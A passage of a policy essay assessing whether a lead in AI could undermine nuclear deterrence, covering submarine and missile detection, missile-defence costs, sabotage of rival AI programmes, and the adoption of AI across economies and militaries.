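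That thousandfold gap is ten times the gap in the extreme outcome of RAND's economic model, so a larger economy alone may not be decisive. But North Korea also has China's support, and a much richer state could use its wealth to build weapons that threaten a rival's nuclear forces. The argument also doesn't apply to the many countries without nuclear weapons or a nuclear ally.

### Finding every weapon

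Submarines are the hardest part of a nuclear force to find. Radar hardly works through seawater, sound arrives distorted, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. AI might find more of them by combining data from sonar, sensors that detect the magnetic disturbance from a steel hull, and radar images of faint wakes on the surface. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) also suggests using satellites that scan the sea with lasers, which at certain frequencies can detect submarines within 200 metres of the surface in clear weather. But he accepts that satellites would reveal positions only temporarily, and that underwater drones would have to follow the submarines.

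A defender can respond in many ways, such as jamming sensors, playing recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers, and keeping its real submarines close to home, as Russia and China generally do. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the Atlantic, but never good enough for a disarming strike. Winter-Levy cites a study by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least another 20 years.

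Russia and China also carry missiles on trucks. AI seems well suited to finding these trucks, because the United States probably has far more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can study. But a defender doesn't need advanced AI to make the trucks harder to find. Lalwani points out that it can put netting over roads, build decoys, and move the real trucks under cloud cover or at night.

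The attacker has to destroy nearly everything at once, because a single surviving submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads. Suppose a rival has 200 separate targets and each strike has an independent 99 per cent chance of success. The chance of destroying all of them is 0.99^200, or 13 per cent. Raising that to 90 per cent would require a success rate of 99.95 per cent against each target. Real failures would not be independent, since a decoy that fooled the system once would probably fool it repeatedly. This makes complete success more likely than in the calculation above, but it also makes it more likely that many weapons survive.

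An attacker could instead try to stop the order to retaliate. The US nuclear command system has more than 150 parts, and some states have command bunkers 700 metres underground. Winter-Levy thinks cyberattacks might at least delay a response until other weapons arrived. But some states have prepared to retaliate without their leaders. British submarines carry a letter in which the prime minister may have ordered the commander to strike back if an attack has destroyed the country, and the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to trigger retaliation automatically.

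### Building the hardware in time

Missile defence would have to stop whatever survived. According to Winter-Levy, the United States is discussing a system that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's long-range missiles, but not Russia's. Attackers can add decoys more cheaply than defenders can add interceptors. Even a system that stopped every missile would not stop a nuclear torpedo or a smuggled bomb.

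Pimpale thinks AI could overcome this by making military hardware about ten times cheaper by the mid-2030s. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million, so the defender cannot afford to keep up. If AI reduced the interceptor's price to $100,000, defence would cost less than attack, but that would be a hundredfold reduction. The tenfold reduction he forecasts would only make the interceptor as expensive as the missile, not counting any interceptors used on decoys.

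Pimpale's own evidence suggests that even a tenfold reduction in costs would be difficult. At the two rocket companies whose accounts he uses, research and development takes 28–48 per cent of spending, and administration and sales another 21–22 per cent. If AI did all of this for nothing, total costs would fall only two- to threefold, because the cost of making and launching the rockets would remain. To reach tenfold, AI would also have to remove about 70–80 per cent of that cost. Pimpale argues that much of the price of parts also goes on design and testing. For example, a device that measures which way a satellite is pointing can cost over $100,000 but contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of components.

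A lead of seven or even 19 months in models would end long before the mid-2030s unless it kept growing. A rival would still have to build countermeasures, but it could start before its models caught up, because large numbers of new satellites and interceptors are hard to hide.

Better analysis of existing satellite data would be much harder to detect, and a closed programme would make it harder still. Such analysis is probably the quickest way for an AI lead to threaten nuclear forces. Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that very fast AI progress could create dangerous periods before the weaker side adapted, although the leader would also need time to test its systems and change its military plans.

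### Whether a leader would act

Lalwani asks whether a president would trust an AI system's map of every Chinese nuclear weapon. Nobody could test the map without attacking, and if it were wrong, Chinese retaliation might destroy American cities.

Strategists disagree about how much of a rival's nuclear arsenal an attack must destroy. Most academics in the field think that unless an attacker can destroy almost everything, the exact number of surviving weapons hardly matters. A rival that lost 90 per cent of its 300 warheads could still devastate a country with the remaining 30. The US government has long taken the "damage limitation" view, under which losing two cities is very different from losing 20. On that view, AI could make American threats more credible even if it never made a strike safe. Pimpale adds that more accurate, lower-yield weapons might reduce deaths in the target country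 from millions to tens of thousands, which would weaken one moral restraint on attacking.

A rival might give way simply because it believed its forces were vulnerable. But it might instead build more weapons, put them on higher alert or let junior commanders launch them. Each of these steps would make the rival harder to disarm and raise the risk of accidental war.

### Sabotage before the lead matures

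Rivals could try to stop the leading state before it gained a decisive advantage. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that a state openly seeking a monopoly on superintelligence would provoke sabotage, including attacks on its data centres (summarised in Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence*). They call the resulting stand-off "mutual assured AI malfunction", after mutual assured destruction. Each state holds back because it expects its rivals to disable any project that gets too far ahead.

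Such sabotage could begin with spying and hidden interference in training, and escalate to open cyberattacks or missile strikes. It could shrink the leader's advantage without destroying the programme. If a rival secretly corrupted a 100-day training run and the run had to start again, the leader could lose almost half of a seven-month lead.

Critics doubt that the threat of sabotage would deter as reliably as nuclear retaliation does. A rival would first need to know how far the project had got. Satellites could show it new buildings and power lines, but not a better algorithm, and a closed programme would publish nothing. Pimpale thinks sabotage would also have to come before the leader has trained sufficiently capable systems, when the evidence of danger is weakest. A programme that trained its models at several sites might survive the loss of one.

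Physical attacks on data centres or researchers also risk escalation, and Pimpale expects them to start wars. Israel and the United States attacked Iran's nuclear sites at Natanz and Fordow, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to respond with, whereas China and the United States both have them. Fear of retaliation would therefore protect the leader's data centres from open attack by the weaker state, just as it protects the weaker state from the leader.

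The threat is more plausible against a single national project than against several companies. A programme drawing 18 gigawatts would be hard to hide, and merging a country's laboratories would show rivals that the state was trying to get far ahead. The two sides could agree to limit computing power or satellites instead, but Pimpale sees little reason for the leader to sign a treaty that mainly helps its rival.

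### Invention or wide adoption

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, told a US Senate committee that a state's long-term growth depends more on adopting a general-purpose technology across its economy than on being first to invent it (*National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, 2023). He cites an estimate that 93 per cent of productivity gains in rich countries came from knowledge that originated abroad. His main warning is that observers overestimated the Soviet Union's technological strength because they judged it by its inventions, which its economy was poor at adopting.

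Ding's book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* bases the argument on Britain, the United States, Germany and Japan, according to Good Authority's *Who will win the AI race?* (2025). *Diffuse and Democratize* (Masoud, 2026) describes two of the historical examples. Electricity transformed American productivity only decades after the dynamo was invented, once factories had reorganised and workers had retrained. Britain tried to stop its steam engineers from emigrating during the Industrial Revolution, but they left anyway and industry spread.

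Ding's figures for China are now old. On innovation measures from 2020, China's average world rank was 13.8, close to the US average of 11.9. On adoption measures, China averaged 47.2 and the United States 26.9. He also repeated a claim that Chinese language models trailed foreign ones by years, but later measurements contradict this, showing lags of several months. His general argument does not depend on China being behind, and in RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025) he still describes the contest as a marathon of adoption, not a sprint to AGI.

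If AI resembles electricity, a state that kept its models out of its own economy for decades would lose most of their value. It would lose much less by keeping them out for a year or two, since companies take years to reorganise around a new technology. But rivals could use slightly weaker models in their own economies during that time, and in RAND's economic model, a leader that trails in adoption can lose its technical lead.

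Ding says his argument applies less to military power than to economic growth. Soviet history supports the distinction, because the civilian economy fell behind while the country kept a nuclear force the United States could not safely attack. A closed AI state might likewise remain a formidable military power while becoming poorer than its rivals, but it would be far from dominating them.

### How much use inside government would help

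A closed programme could still supply models to soldiers, officials and government scientists. In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Kahl and Mitre treat adoption by national security organisations and adoption across the economy as separate races, so a state could win one and lose the other.

Governments are often slow to adopt new models. Graylin writes that approving a model for the US military's secret networks can take over 12 months. He cites reports that American officers planned recent operations against Iran with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was 20 months old. If the leader is seven months ahead but takes 12 months to approve each model, a rival that takes three months will put an equally good model into service two months before the leader does. If the leader takes only one month, it will put the model into service nine months before the rival does.

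The Pentagon aims to adopt commercial models within 30 days of their public release, according to Dotterrer. A state programme might be faster if it tested its models for military use during training. It would also need versions that run on ships and aircraft without a connection to a data centre, and people who understand both the software and combat. Dotterrer, who trained in the Army's AI programme, reports that its graduates have worse promotion prospects than other officers, which pushes some to leave.

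Using the models only inside government would do more for military strength than for economic growth. The US federal government, including active-duty troops, employs only about 2 per cent of the country's workers, so doubling those workers' output would add little to the economy. China could use its models in much more of its economy without opening them to the public, because state-owned companies produce roughly a quarter of its output by common estimates. Supplying those companies would recover more of the gains Ding describes, but it would also make the models easier to steal.
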